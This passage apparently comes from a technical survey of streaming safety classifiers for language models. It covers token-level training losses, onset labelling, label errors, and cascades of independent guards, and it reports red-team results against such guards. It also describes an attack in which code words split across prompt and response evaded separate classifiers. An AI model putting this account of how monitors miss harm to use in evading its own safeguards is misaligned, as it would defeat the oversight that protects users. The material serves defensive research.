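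Cunningham and colleagues wanted a loss that would barely penalize the guard for scoring the opening as harmless. Their guard, a linear probe on the protected model's activations, gives each token a logit, z_t. A logit is a score before conversion to a probability, with 0 corresponding to a probability of 0.5, +4 to about 0.98 and −4 to about 0.02.

They first smooth the logits by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

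z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

If one token in a 16-token window has a logit of +4 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −3.5. More than half of the tokens would need a logit of +4 to bring the average above zero. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces this window and requires storing only one number.

The loss then has to give little weight to positions that the guard considers harmless and a lot to those it considers harmful. Exponentials of the smoothed logits do this, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1:

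w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_j/τ)

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)),

where σ converts a logit to a probability and the temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very high temperature makes them equal, and a temperature near zero puts almost all the weight on the highest logit. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their logits. At τ = 1, the setting that Cunningham and colleagues used, a position at −4 gets exp(−4 − 4) = exp(−8) ≈ 1/3000 of the weight of a position at +4.

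The effect is easiest to see in exchanges with 150 scored positions, where the numbers below are smoothed logits:

| Scores | Label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at −4, then 50 at +4 | Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| 149 at −4, one at +4 | Safe | 0.04 | 3.83 |
| All 150 at −4 | Harmful | 4.02 | 4.02 |

In the first row, the guard correctly treats the opening as harmless and flags the harm when it appears. Equal weights penalize it heavily for the opening, while softmax weights barely penalize it. In the second row, a single false alarm dominates the softmax-weighted loss, just as it would decide the outcome in live use. The last row shows that the guard can't get a low loss by never raising an alarm, because equal logits give every position equal weight.

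The weights are deliberately asymmetric. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would also emphasize confident mistakes, but it would penalize the guard for confidently classifying a harmless opening as harmless.

The loss does little to reward early detection. If only the last 10 of the 50 harmful positions in the first row scored +4, the softmax-weighted loss would rise from 0.02 to just 0.04. The loss also doesn't specify which positions should score high, so the guard has to learn this by comparing many harmful and harmless exchanges, as it does with a pooling rule.

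Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights, less often against probes with one of them, and least often against the probe with both. The combination also beat the running maximum and the gradual version from Sharma and colleagues. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

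The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger guards did. The test counts an attack as blocked if the guard raises a flag anywhere in the response, even after some of the harmful content has appeared. The result therefore supports using the loss to get good whole-response decisions from a streaming guard, but it doesn't show that the token scores rise in the right place.

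### Sampling what might come next

The Qwen team locates the point where a response becomes unsafe by generating other endings. Several language models continue each prefix of an unsafe response, Qwen3Guard's whole-response version scores the completed texts, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, checks the prefix itself. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a threshold of 85% unsafe continuations matched human judgments well in pilot tests.

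The method uses a judge because continuations can make a harmless prefix seem harmful. Some language models will write something harmful after almost any opening if the prompt asks for it. In the lock answer, 90% of continuations might be harmful after "To open it, you need", but the user has learned nothing yet. The judge would label that prefix safe, and the search would continue to the point where the answer names the tool or explains how to use it.

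The search removes the shared-prefix problem because a harmless opening gets a target of 0 whatever follows it. But it takes a lot of computation. With sixteen continuations per prefix, for example, a 500-token response would need 8,000 continuations, each with its own safety check.

Kavumba and colleagues use the same kind of sampling for StreamGuard, their streaming guard, but skip the search for an onset. They use the average harm score as the target for every token except the last, which gets the original label. When two exchanges have the same opening, the targets for that opening are the same in both, so the loss no longer trains the guard toward conflicting labels for the same text.

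These targets are also attached to stretches of text rather than to token positions, so they are easy to reuse with models that tokenize text differently. Using targets built for a Llama guard, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model reached an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama guard of the same size.

The largest StreamGuard, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than Qwen3Guard's streaming models:

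| Guard | Average F1, six response benchmarks | Unsafe responses missed | Safe XSTest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 8B | 81.9 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming 8B | 80.4 | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming 4B | 81.0 | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The misses come from the Qwen team's own test of 813 unsafe responses. StreamGuard also flagged slightly more of these responses before the end of the sentence where the harm began, though in 91% of cases the harm began in the first sentence.

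It is hard to attribute these gains to the forecasts, because StreamGuard also differs from Qwen3Guard in its underlying model and training data. A fair test would train the same model on the same responses three times, using copied labels, searched-for onsets and forecasts. Kavumba and colleagues compare only different ways of building the forecasts. In one comparison, average F1 was 81.9 when they supervised about one token in eight and 81.1 when they supervised about one in four. More targets should not make a guard worse, so this 0.8-point gap is probably due to chance. StreamGuard's lead over the smaller Qwen3Guard model is only slightly larger, so it may be due to chance too.

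Changing how the continuations' scores were combined made a bigger difference. Using the highest score instead of the mean trains the guard to treat a prefix as dangerous if even one continuation is bad. Misses fell to 3.8%, but false alarms on XSTest rose to 6.8% and average F1 fell to 79.0. Using the lowest score raised misses to 8.6% and lowered false alarms to 4.1%.

The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. With Llama 3 8B alone, the guard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses in time, and with Qwen2.5 7B alone, 85.9%. The reference version, which mixes two models from each family, flagged 92.6%. A provider might get different results with the model it wants to protect, because the same opening can lead to an unsafe response from one model but not from another.

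### Writing responses with a known onset

Researchers can also decide where the harm will begin before the text is written. Lenin and colleagues did this for part of HaloGuard 2.0's training data. A language model wrote a safe opening, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal, and then a harmful continuation as a separate piece. The harm begins where the two pieces join, so nobody has to search for the onset.

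They built the second corpus because the first had almost no responses that changed from safe to unsafe. Of the first corpus's 144,721 unsafe responses, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. For those, marking where the harm starts gives the same token labels as copying the response's label to every token. In the second corpus, 27,280 of the 53,282 unsafe responses start with safe text. Each is also paired with a safe response that answers the same prompt in similar words, partly to stop the guard from judging the prompt alone.

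The loss weights tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times as heavily as other tokens in the first round of training and three times as heavily in the second. In a 500-token response with its onset in the middle, these 33 tokens make up under 7% of the text but supply about a quarter of the total weight in the first round. This trains the guard to detect when the response changes, which the softmax-weighted loss does not do.

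An onset made this way marks exactly where the generator was meant to turn harmful, but the first few words of the continuation may still be harmless. If harmful continuations tend to start with a change of style, a guard could also learn to detect the join itself. Lenin and colleagues had a related problem when different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. The guard became much better at telling twins apart, but its average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16. They suspect that it had partly learned to recognize which model wrote each twin, and they now use the same model for both.

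After the second round of training, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. That gain can't be attributed to exact onsets alone, because the new data also added safe twins and targeted the guard's known mistakes. The multilingual guard's results suggest that exact onsets aren't essential for good whole-response verdicts. It had no onset labels outside English, and Lenin and colleagues labelled every unsafe response in PolyGuardMix as unsafe from its first token. After a round of corrective training, it reached an F1 of 83.1, five points ahead of the best earlier guard with comparable scores. The corrective examples were based on its failures on the same benchmark, which probably raised its score.

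### Using features that a model already has

*NExT-Guard* uses no token labels. It assumes that a guard must already represent danger internally, token by token, to judge a complete response. If so, finding the right signals in the guard's activations would make it unnecessary to train it again to score tokens.

The method finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. The autoencoder learns the features without safety labels, and the method uses whole-response labels only to choose which features to watch.

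For each response in a labelled sample, the method records the highest activation that each feature reaches on any token. It then gives feature j the score

s_j = (mean on unsafe responses − mean on safe responses) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe).

A feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe responses and 0.2 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2, scores 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. A feature with averages of 3.0 and 1.0 scores only 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.4 if it varies much more, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 1.0. The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. During generation, each token's risk is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its s_j, and generation stops when that sum crosses a threshold.

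A variant called NExT-Guard* picks the three features that best separate safe from unsafe responses, and labels a token unsafe if one of them is active and the whole response is unsafe. It then uses these labels to train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which judges each token from up to 10,000 features.

*NExT-Guard* reports these F1 scores on responses:

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
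|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| NExT-Guard* | 83.3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard streaming 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |

NExT-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard comes entirely from SafeRLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. On the other two datasets, NExT-Guard averages 82.1 and Qwen3Guard averages 83.7. SafeRLHF is also an odd test because about 55% of the responses in the version that Lenin and colleagues used are unsafe, so flagging everything would score about 71, better than every other guard in NExT-Guard's comparison. Those guards probably learned a more lenient policy than the one behind SafeRLHF's labels. NExT-Guard chose its features with training data from existing safety datasets, and if SafeRLHF was among them, the features may fit its policy better.

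On user prompts, NExT-Guard's average F1 is 90.8, against 84.4 for the best rival streaming guard. This comparison seems to depend on which mode of Qwen3Guard is used. The Qwen3Guard scores are close to those the Qwen team published for "loose" mode, which treats controversial content as safe. In "strict" mode, the published scores for the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard average 90.7 on the same three datasets.

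Even so, a method that uses no token labels did well to match guards trained on them. But the result may not depend on safety training. When the researchers took features from Qwen3-8B, a general language model not trained as a guard, F1 on the three response datasets was still between 80 and 85. The useful features may therefore capture dangerous subjects in general, which a language model has to represent anyway, rather than a guard's judgment of the response.

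### When the whole-response label is wrong

If a labeller wrongly marks a plain refusal as unsafe, copying that label to every token trains the guard to classify every prefix as unsafe, starting with "I". The softmax-weighted loss concentrates the same error on the part the guard already scores as most unsafe, which might be a sentence saying that burglary is a crime.

The Qwen team's search gives some protection, because a refusal is unlikely to both lead to 85% harmful continuations and fail the judge's check. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't say what happens to an "unsafe" response in which the search finds no onset. In StreamGuard, the wrong label affects only the last token, so the guard gets conflicting targets for almost identical text, perhaps 0.02 just before the final full stop and 1 just after it.

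HaloGuard 2.0's English data has more checks. In the first corpus, a judge had to quote the words that made a response unsafe, so if it mistakenly quoted a harmless phrase, every token after that phrase would be labeled unsafe. When two judges disagreed, Lenin and colleagues left the response out of the loss. In the second corpus, a label stays wrong only if the generator's output differs from what was intended and an independent judge doesn't detect the mismatch. The multilingual data has the same weakness as any copied label.

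The opposite mistake is to mark a harmful response as safe. Copied labels then train the guard to treat the instructions themselves as harmless, and softmax weights make this worse. In the earlier example with 100 positions at −4 and 50 at +4, a wrong "safe" label gives a loss of 1.35 with equal weights but 4.02 with softmax weights. The heavy penalty that softmax weights place on false alarms falls on correct detections when the label is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues used probabilities from a larger classifier as labels, which should soften the penalty in doubtful cases, though they found that yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

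The Qwen team's search examines only responses already labelled "unsafe" or "controversial", so it misses harmful responses mislabelled as safe, and every token in them keeps the safe label. An early experiment by Lenin and colleagues suggests that such labels can also affect how a guard judges other responses. They relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard had started to treat entire topics as safe.

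NExT-Guard is less sensitive to random labeling errors because each label only contributes to an average. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the difference between the two means shrinks by 20% for every feature, so the feature ranking should change little. NExT-Guard* is more sensitive because wrongly labeling a response "safe" also labels all its tokens safe.

Sampling continuations has a similar averaging effect. If the scoring model randomly misjudges one of sixteen continuations, StreamGuard's target moves by at most 1/16. But averaging can't correct a mistake that the scoring model makes every time. Kavumba and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter whole-response model to score their continuations, and the Qwen team used the whole-response version of its own guard. If that model consistently fails to flag a certain kind of harm, all sixteen continuations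 can get low scores, and the streaming guard learns to miss that harm too.

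## The case for keeping the two verdicts independent

When a streaming guard inherits another guard's errors, both miss the same harmful responses. Their verdicts agree, so nobody has a reason to review them. A provider could instead build the span-level and whole-response guards separately, with different models or training data, and treat every contradiction as a sign that one of them may be wrong.

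### What a contradiction proves

Suppose two guards answer the same yes-or-no question, whether a response breaks the policy. One combines span scores by a stated rule and the other reads the whole response. If both are right, they give the same answer. So whenever they differ, one of them is wrong, and with only two possible answers the other must be right. Let e₁ and e₂ be the guards' error rates, and b the share of responses on which both are wrong. Their disagreement rate is then

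d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Since b can't be negative, d is at most e₁ + e₂, so at least one guard must have an error rate of d/2 or more. If the guards disagree on 80 out of 1,000 responses, we know without labeling any of them that at least one guard is wrong on 40 or more.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, builds alarms from this kind of reasoning. The alarms use only how often each judge gives each answer, and they go off when no possible answer key would let all the judges reach a required accuracy. For example, if one guard flags 50 of 1,000 responses and another flags 250 of the same 1,000, they must disagree on at least 200, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of the responses.

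In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the first, the second or a tie. The creators called ten ties and GPT-4 only three. Given how often each judge chose each label, no answer key would let both score above about 46% on all three labels. GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%, so an alarm set at 50% would have been correct, but the 46% bound greatly understated the problem.

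The bound doesn't identify which guard is wrong, and it holds only if both guards follow the same policy and the rule for combining spans is sound.

### What agreement proves

Complete agreement proves much less. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that it is consistent with every combination of error rates. For example, two guards that judge every response safe always agree, no matter how many of those responses are harmful.

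The table shows why the overlap between errors matters. Each row assumes 1,000 unsafe responses and two guards that each miss 100 of them.

| How the misses overlap | Both guards miss | Guards disagree | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as chance predicts | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| Half of them are shared | 50 | 100 | 0.44 |
| All of them are shared | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The guards are equally accurate in every row, but a reviewer who checked all the disagreements would find 180 misses in the first row and none in the last.

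The last column is a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared the mistakes of people and neural networks on the same images. It is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of cases that both guards get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. In the middle row, both guards are right 850 times and both are wrong 50 times, so the observed share is 0.90. The expected share is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and κ is 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44. Unlike the disagreement rate, κ requires correct labels.

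Agreement can show that errors are rare if we add assumptions. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, studied a method in which two classifiers learn from different views of the same item. For example, to decide whether a name refers to a person or a place, one classifier might read the name and the other the words around it. Their analysis assumes that the views are independent given the true label. For guards, this means that once we know a response is unsafe, knowing that one guard missed it doesn't help us predict whether the other did. The verdicts can then be correlated only because both depend on the label, so guards that agree a lot must be picking up a lot about the label.

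Their theorem turns this into a bound. Take the responses that guard 2 calls unsafe, and let a be the share of them that guard 1 calls safe. Leaving out sampling error, guard 1's miss rate is at most

a / (1 − 2a).

If a is 0.10, guard 1 misses at most 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% of unsafe responses. The same formula, applied to the responses that guard 2 calls safe, limits guard 1's false alarms. The theorem applies only if a and the corresponding share for safe verdicts are both below one half. Two guards that call every response safe don't qualify, because there are no "unsafe" verdicts from which to calculate a. The full theorem adds a margin for sampling error. This margin grows with the complexity of the classifiers because the bound has to hold even for a pair chosen for its high agreement.

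Even then, both guards could have the labels swapped, calling safe responses unsafe and unsafe ones safe. Ruling this out requires labelled responses, though a small number is enough.

The harder problem is the independence assumption, which Dasgupta and colleagues call "at best only approximately true in practice". Some unsafe responses are harder to recognize than others, so both guards might miss three bland sentences about locks and empty flats. Both might also flag every answer about lock-picking, including the harmless ones. In either case, something other than the correct label makes the guards agree.

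Some training methods avoid rewarding a model for giving the same wrong answer twice. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes training multimodal models on pairs of inputs that mean the same thing. The model gets a bonus for consistent answers only if both are correct.

### Two heads on one encoder

Two scorers that share an encoder, as in SCM, can't be independent in this sense, because both work from the same internal vectors. Suppose a user has told the model to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavouring", and the encoder represents the response as cooking advice. Neither scorer then has the information it needs to flag the response. The scorers can still disagree when one of them wrongly scores an accurate representation, but an encoder error tends to affect both.

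Research on images supports part of this. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) found that one network predicting several properties of a scene gave more consistent outputs than a set of separate specialist networks, though the difference was marginal in one comparison. But Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, found that predictions from a shared encoder still conflicted unless training explicitly discouraged it. A contradiction between two heads is therefore worth checking, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate guards.

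In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built a family of small guard models, with 145 to 209 million parameters, that use one encoder to mark personal data in a text and classify the whole text for safety in a single pass. They trained the models on 467,273 examples with up to six sets of labels each, one for spans and five for the whole text. Only 108,702 examples have span labels. Minko and colleagues describe no loss term or rule that ties the marked spans to the safety verdict, so the encoder seems to be the only link between them.

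GLiNER Guard provides little evidence about contradictions, though, because one of its outputs marks personal data and the other classifies the whole response as safe or unsafe. A reply that repeats a customer's delivery address can be safe, and instructions for opening a neighbour's lock can be unsafe without containing any personal data. The outputs could contradict each other only under a policy that banned personal data from responses.

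The effect of enforcing agreement would also depend on the rule that links spans to the whole-response verdict. On addresses, one version of the model had an F1 of only 0.5% when spans had to match exactly, largely because it marked the street and the city separately. After software merged the pieces, F1 rose to 65.9%. A rule that flags a response for containing any personal data would give the same verdict with or without the merging.

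### Guards that read different evidence

Anthropic's work offers the best evidence that separate classifiers can complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the protected model's activations and compared it with two external classifiers, which are language models that read the text. Each classifier ranked attempted attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking correlated less with the larger external classifier's ranking than the two external classifiers' rankings correlated with each other.

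Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger external classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. It also blocked more than averaging the logits of the two external classifiers, which gave only a modest gain.

Cunningham and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that the probe's errors are more independent. That is plausible, but a rank correlation compares scores, not errors, and two classifiers can rank attacks differently while missing the same ones. The probe alone also let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier, so it might have improved the pair more even if its errors overlapped just as much. Calculating κ for both pairs would be a direct test.

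Their production system uses the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the final logit is

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, about 5,500 of every 100,000 requests went to a second check, and the system flagged 50 (0.05%). The second check lets the probe mark many harmless exchanges as suspicious without making the system refuse them.

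People paid to attack the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade without a probe. At that rate we would expect 1.7 in 198,000, so the improvement could easily be chance. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the new system uses about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade.

This evidence about span-level and whole-response verdicts is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues trained every classifier on labels for the whole exchange, and each can read everything up to the current token. They found evidence that combining different kinds of classifier is useful, but they didn't compare span-level verdicts with whole-response ones.

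A cascade also reveals contradictions only when the probe flags a response and the external classifier clears it. If the probe clears a harmful response, the external classifier never runs on it. To find such cases, a provider would also have to send a random sample of the cleared traffic to the external classifier.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade in which a probe scores each user prompt. The cascade clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Once the error rate reached its minimum, sending more prompts to Flash raised it again. This suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on some of the prompts it scored most confidently.

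The probe and Flash have different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that unfolded over several turns, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash missed 13.5%. However, the overall gain is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap.

A second classifier doesn't always add accuracy. Minko and colleagues paired their smaller guard with YuFeng-XGuard, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested the pair on responses in many languages:

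| System | Responses sent to the larger guard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, lower threshold | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, higher threshold | 58% | 70.2 |
| Larger guard alone | 100% | 79.2 |

Here the cascade only saves computation. F1 keeps rising as the larger guard makes more of the decisions, and there is no sign that the small guard corrects the larger guard's mistakes.

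Showing two guards different text can make them more independent, but it can also make both of them worse. An earlier Anthropic system had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the response. Attackers got around it by having the model use code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both. Serious vulnerabilities fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, or from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand. The counts are small, and the new classifier was also larger than the old output classifier. Still, a guard that scores each sentence in isolation would have the same weakness, even if its errors were independent of the other guard's.

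### Using the size of the conflict

If the two judgments are scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, they can conflict by a little or a lot. Zamir and colleagues used the size of the conflict to predict errors in computer vision. Their networks estimated several properties of a photographed room, such as the distance to each point and the direction each surface faces. These properties constrain one another, so if one network detects a ball where another outputs a flat surface, at least one is wrong.

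To measure such conflicts, Zamir and colleagues predicted the same property by several routes. They might estimate surface directions straight from the photograph, and also estimate distances first and convert those into surface directions. For each indirect route i, they took the difference D_i between its result and the direct prediction, and compared it with the usual difference for that route:

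energy = the average over all routes of (D_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of D_i over the dataset. This "consistency energy" needs no correct answers, yet its correlation with the true error was 0.67. It was also good at recognizing images from unfamiliar sources, with an AUC of 0.95.

A guard could use the same idea. Suppose the highest span score and the whole-response score usually differ by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A response with scores of 0.90 and 0.35 has a difference of 0.55, which is 3 standard deviations above the average. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 also give opposite verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but their difference is smaller than usual. A reviewer with time for only one of these responses should probably review the first.

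The result may not carry over to guards, though. Zamir and colleagues worked mainly on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, and they leave classification to future work. They had also trained their networks to be consistent, so that the routes agreed on familiar images and disagreed on difficult ones. *Synchronizing Task Behavior* (2025) studied vision models that adapt to new kinds of images while in use. The more closely a model synchronized its tasks, the better it performed on them. This supports the general idea, but the study did not cover safety judgments either.

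### Deciding what to do about a contradiction

Checking contradictions takes reviewers time. If a provider handles a million responses a day and its guards' verdicts conflict on 3% of them, reviewers get 30,000 cases. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work every day, so the provider has to choose which cases to check.

A limited number of human labels can be more useful when the examples to label are chosen well. *Selective sampling semi supervised learning robust multi view learning* (Muslea, 2001) describes an algorithm that learns from two views and asks people to label the most ambiguous examples. On 60 text-classification problems with different degrees of correlation between the views, it clearly outperformed four other algorithms without using more labels.

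But some ambiguous cases aren't worth a reviewer's time. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates two sources of a language model's uncertainty about a label. The model may predict people's labels poorly, or people may disagree among themselves. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. The usual score adds the two together, so choosing cases by that score also gives reviewers some that have no agreed answer. In a test on data with known human disagreement, ranking cases by the first kind of uncertainty used the labelling budget better than ranking by the total, but no better than a simpler rule based on counts. Contradictions between guards probably include both kinds of case, such as a missed set of instructions and an insult that some people would allow.

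For live responses, the provider needs a rule that immediately settles disagreements between the two verdicts. Suppose two independent guards each miss 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If a flag from either guard blocks the response, the system misses 1% of unsafe responses but wrongly blocks about 4% of safe ones. If both guards must flag it, wrongful blocks fall to 0.04%, but misses rise to 19%. A weighted average, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, lets a confident verdict override an uncertain one. If the guards' errors overlap, blocking on either flag prevents fewer misses, and requiring both flags prevents fewer wrongful blocks.

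When a response is streamed, a span-level flag that stops it leaves the whole-response guard without a complete response to judge, but waiting for that guard to confirm the flag loses the benefit of an early verdict. One compromise is to pause at the first flag and have the whole-response guard check the text so far, though its verdict then also covers only part of the response.

Contradictions can also confuse the people who see them. If a moderation tool highlights a sentence as harmful but labels the whole response "safe", a reviewer can't tell whether the highlight is a false alarm or the label is a mistake. A user who loses an answer over one flagged sentence could reasonably ask why another guard judged that answer safe. The provider can show only the final decision and keep both scores in its records, but it must still explain the decision when someone appeals.

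## Is a response unsafe exactly when one of its parts is?

A contradiction between two guards proves that one of them is wrong only if the rule linking the parts to the whole is sound. Li and colleagues trained their guard to follow that rule, and pooling with the maximum builds it in. Under this rule, a response with an unsafe part is unsafe, and an unsafe response has an unsafe part. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A guard that takes the maximum blocks a safe response that contains an unsafe part and lets through an unsafe response that contains none.

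### Safe responses with unsafe parts

Quotation is the clearest case of a safe response with an unsafe part. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can do the same. They paired hateful or misleading posts with replies that refute them. Each reply shares much of its post's wording, with a longest common stretch of 3.4 words on average. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to moderate the same replies, it labeled 9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. These false alarms were over three times as common where GPT-4 had mistaken mention for use (15.8% against 4.5%). Newer models may do better, but any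 guard that scores words without their context will have this problem.

Word order makes the problem worse for a streaming guard. In one of the replies, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate," the guard has to score the false claim before it reaches the refutation, and only the words "The claim that" hint that a refutation may follow.

Sometimes the same quotation is acceptable in one answer and forbidden in another. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. Both sample answers quote the same antisemitic sentence from the 1930s. One introduces it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people, which OpenAI allows. The other adds only that it was a common slogan at the time, which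 OpenAI forbids. No score for the quoted sentence alone can be right for both answers. (The Model Spec instructs a model, not a guard, but a guard that enforced it would need to make the same distinction. OpenAI has since revised it, and the summary of the August revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to these rules.)

Translation and moderation work raise a different difficulty, because the reason the text is acceptable may lie outside the response. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarize or classify material that the user supplies, even if the output would normally break the rules on restricted or sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. The model may not add details that the material lacks. For example, it may translate a question about where to buy cannabis into German. A guard given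 only the German sentence, without the prompt, can't identify it as a translation.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark paper, makes the more general point that safe behaviour depends on whether a model mentions, classifies, translates, reports or acts on a piece of text. It also notes that safety prompts often contain examples of prohibited text. A moderation assistant that quotes an offending sentence to explain its decision could therefore trigger its own guard.

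The problem also arises in audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio, using speech that is harmful by itself but harmless given its background. A hypothetical example is a death threat spoken during a theatre rehearsal. Several language models check each pair of speech and background before it enters the benchmark. The cases are user inputs rather than model responses, but in each one an alarming part belongs to a harmless whole.

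Fiction and warnings can also be safe as a whole but contain parts that are unsafe on their own. OpenAI forbids extreme gore in general but allows it in artistic, historical and news contexts. A warning never to mix bleach with ammonia has to name the mixture, and a guard that scores "mix bleach with ammonia" without the word "never" is scoring dangerous advice.

Defining unsafe parts more narrowly can preserve the rule. Lenin and colleagues define harmful content as text whose presence makes a response unsafe. By that definition, a safe response can never contain harmful content, so the quotation in the critical answer doesn't count as harmful. But a labeller then has to read the rest of the answer before judging the quotation. A labeller who marks anything "harmful or sensitive", as in FineHarm, can judge the sentence by itself, but those labels will break the rule more often.

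### Refusals, disclaimers and corrections

Lenin and colleagues classify 7% of the responses in their first training corpus as "mixed", meaning partly refusing and partly complying. The short policy text that precedes each exchange in their guard's input lists refusals, caveats and academic or defensive framing as safe, but lists a refusal followed by compliance as unsafe.

The Model Spec treats disclaimers the same way. In one forbidden answer, the model describes ISIS as a terrorist organization, says it doesn't endorse the group's views, and then writes a recruitment pamphlet. OpenAI comments that the content is "disallowed, even with a disclaimer".

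Li and Zhan sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, admonishing answers and harmful ones. An admonishing answer warns the user, often by citing laws, and they count it as safe. This fits the other two policies as long as the answer only admonishes. Their scheme has no separate class for an answer that warns the user and then gives the requested instructions.

Framing probably excuses a quotation but not a pamphlet because of how each causes harm. Instructions for opening a lock work just as well after a lecture about burglary. An insult or a false claim does much of its harm through what the writer asserts, which a critical frame changes. The pamphlet is a mixture of the two, because the disclaimer changes what the chatbot asserts, but the user can copy the pamphlet without the disclaimer.

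The same distinction helps with corrections. Suppose a chatbot gives too high a maximum dose for a painkiller, then corrects it two sentences later. Someone who reads to the end has the right dose, so a whole-response guard could reasonably judge the answer safe. Someone who reads the answer as it appears and stops at the first figure is in danger. By contrast, no later sentence could make a working set of burglary instructions useless.

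Lenin and colleagues use a latched verdict, so a later correction can't reverse a verdict of unsafe. That suits instructions, but it suits the painkiller answer only if the policy covers what the user might read at any moment rather than what the finished answer tells them.

A refuted quotation is different again, because the early text is only unclear and never misleads anyone who reads the full sentence. Lenin and colleagues label every token of a safe response as safe, including tokens that look bad until the refutation appears. This trains their guard to classify such a quotation as harmless from the start, but in live use it must still predict whether a refutation will follow.

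### Unsafe responses without an unsafe part

People sometimes judge a text harmful without being able to point to any harmful words. In the training set for SemEval-2021 Task 5, the competition on toxic posts, 485 of the 7,939 posts (6.1%) are toxic but have no marked span, according to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that the share of such posts is 19.7% in the competition's test set and 1.8% among toxic posts in HateXplain. It attributes these cases to implicit toxicity, where no specific span is responsible.

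That explanation can't cover all of them. One post without a marked span calls some people "silver spoon parasites", and "parasites" was an obvious word to mark. The share also triples between two parts of the same competition, which suggests it depends heavily on how the annotators worked. Still, these human figures are in the same range as the 8.7% of harmful responses that FineHarm's filter discarded because a language model found no harmful sentence in them.

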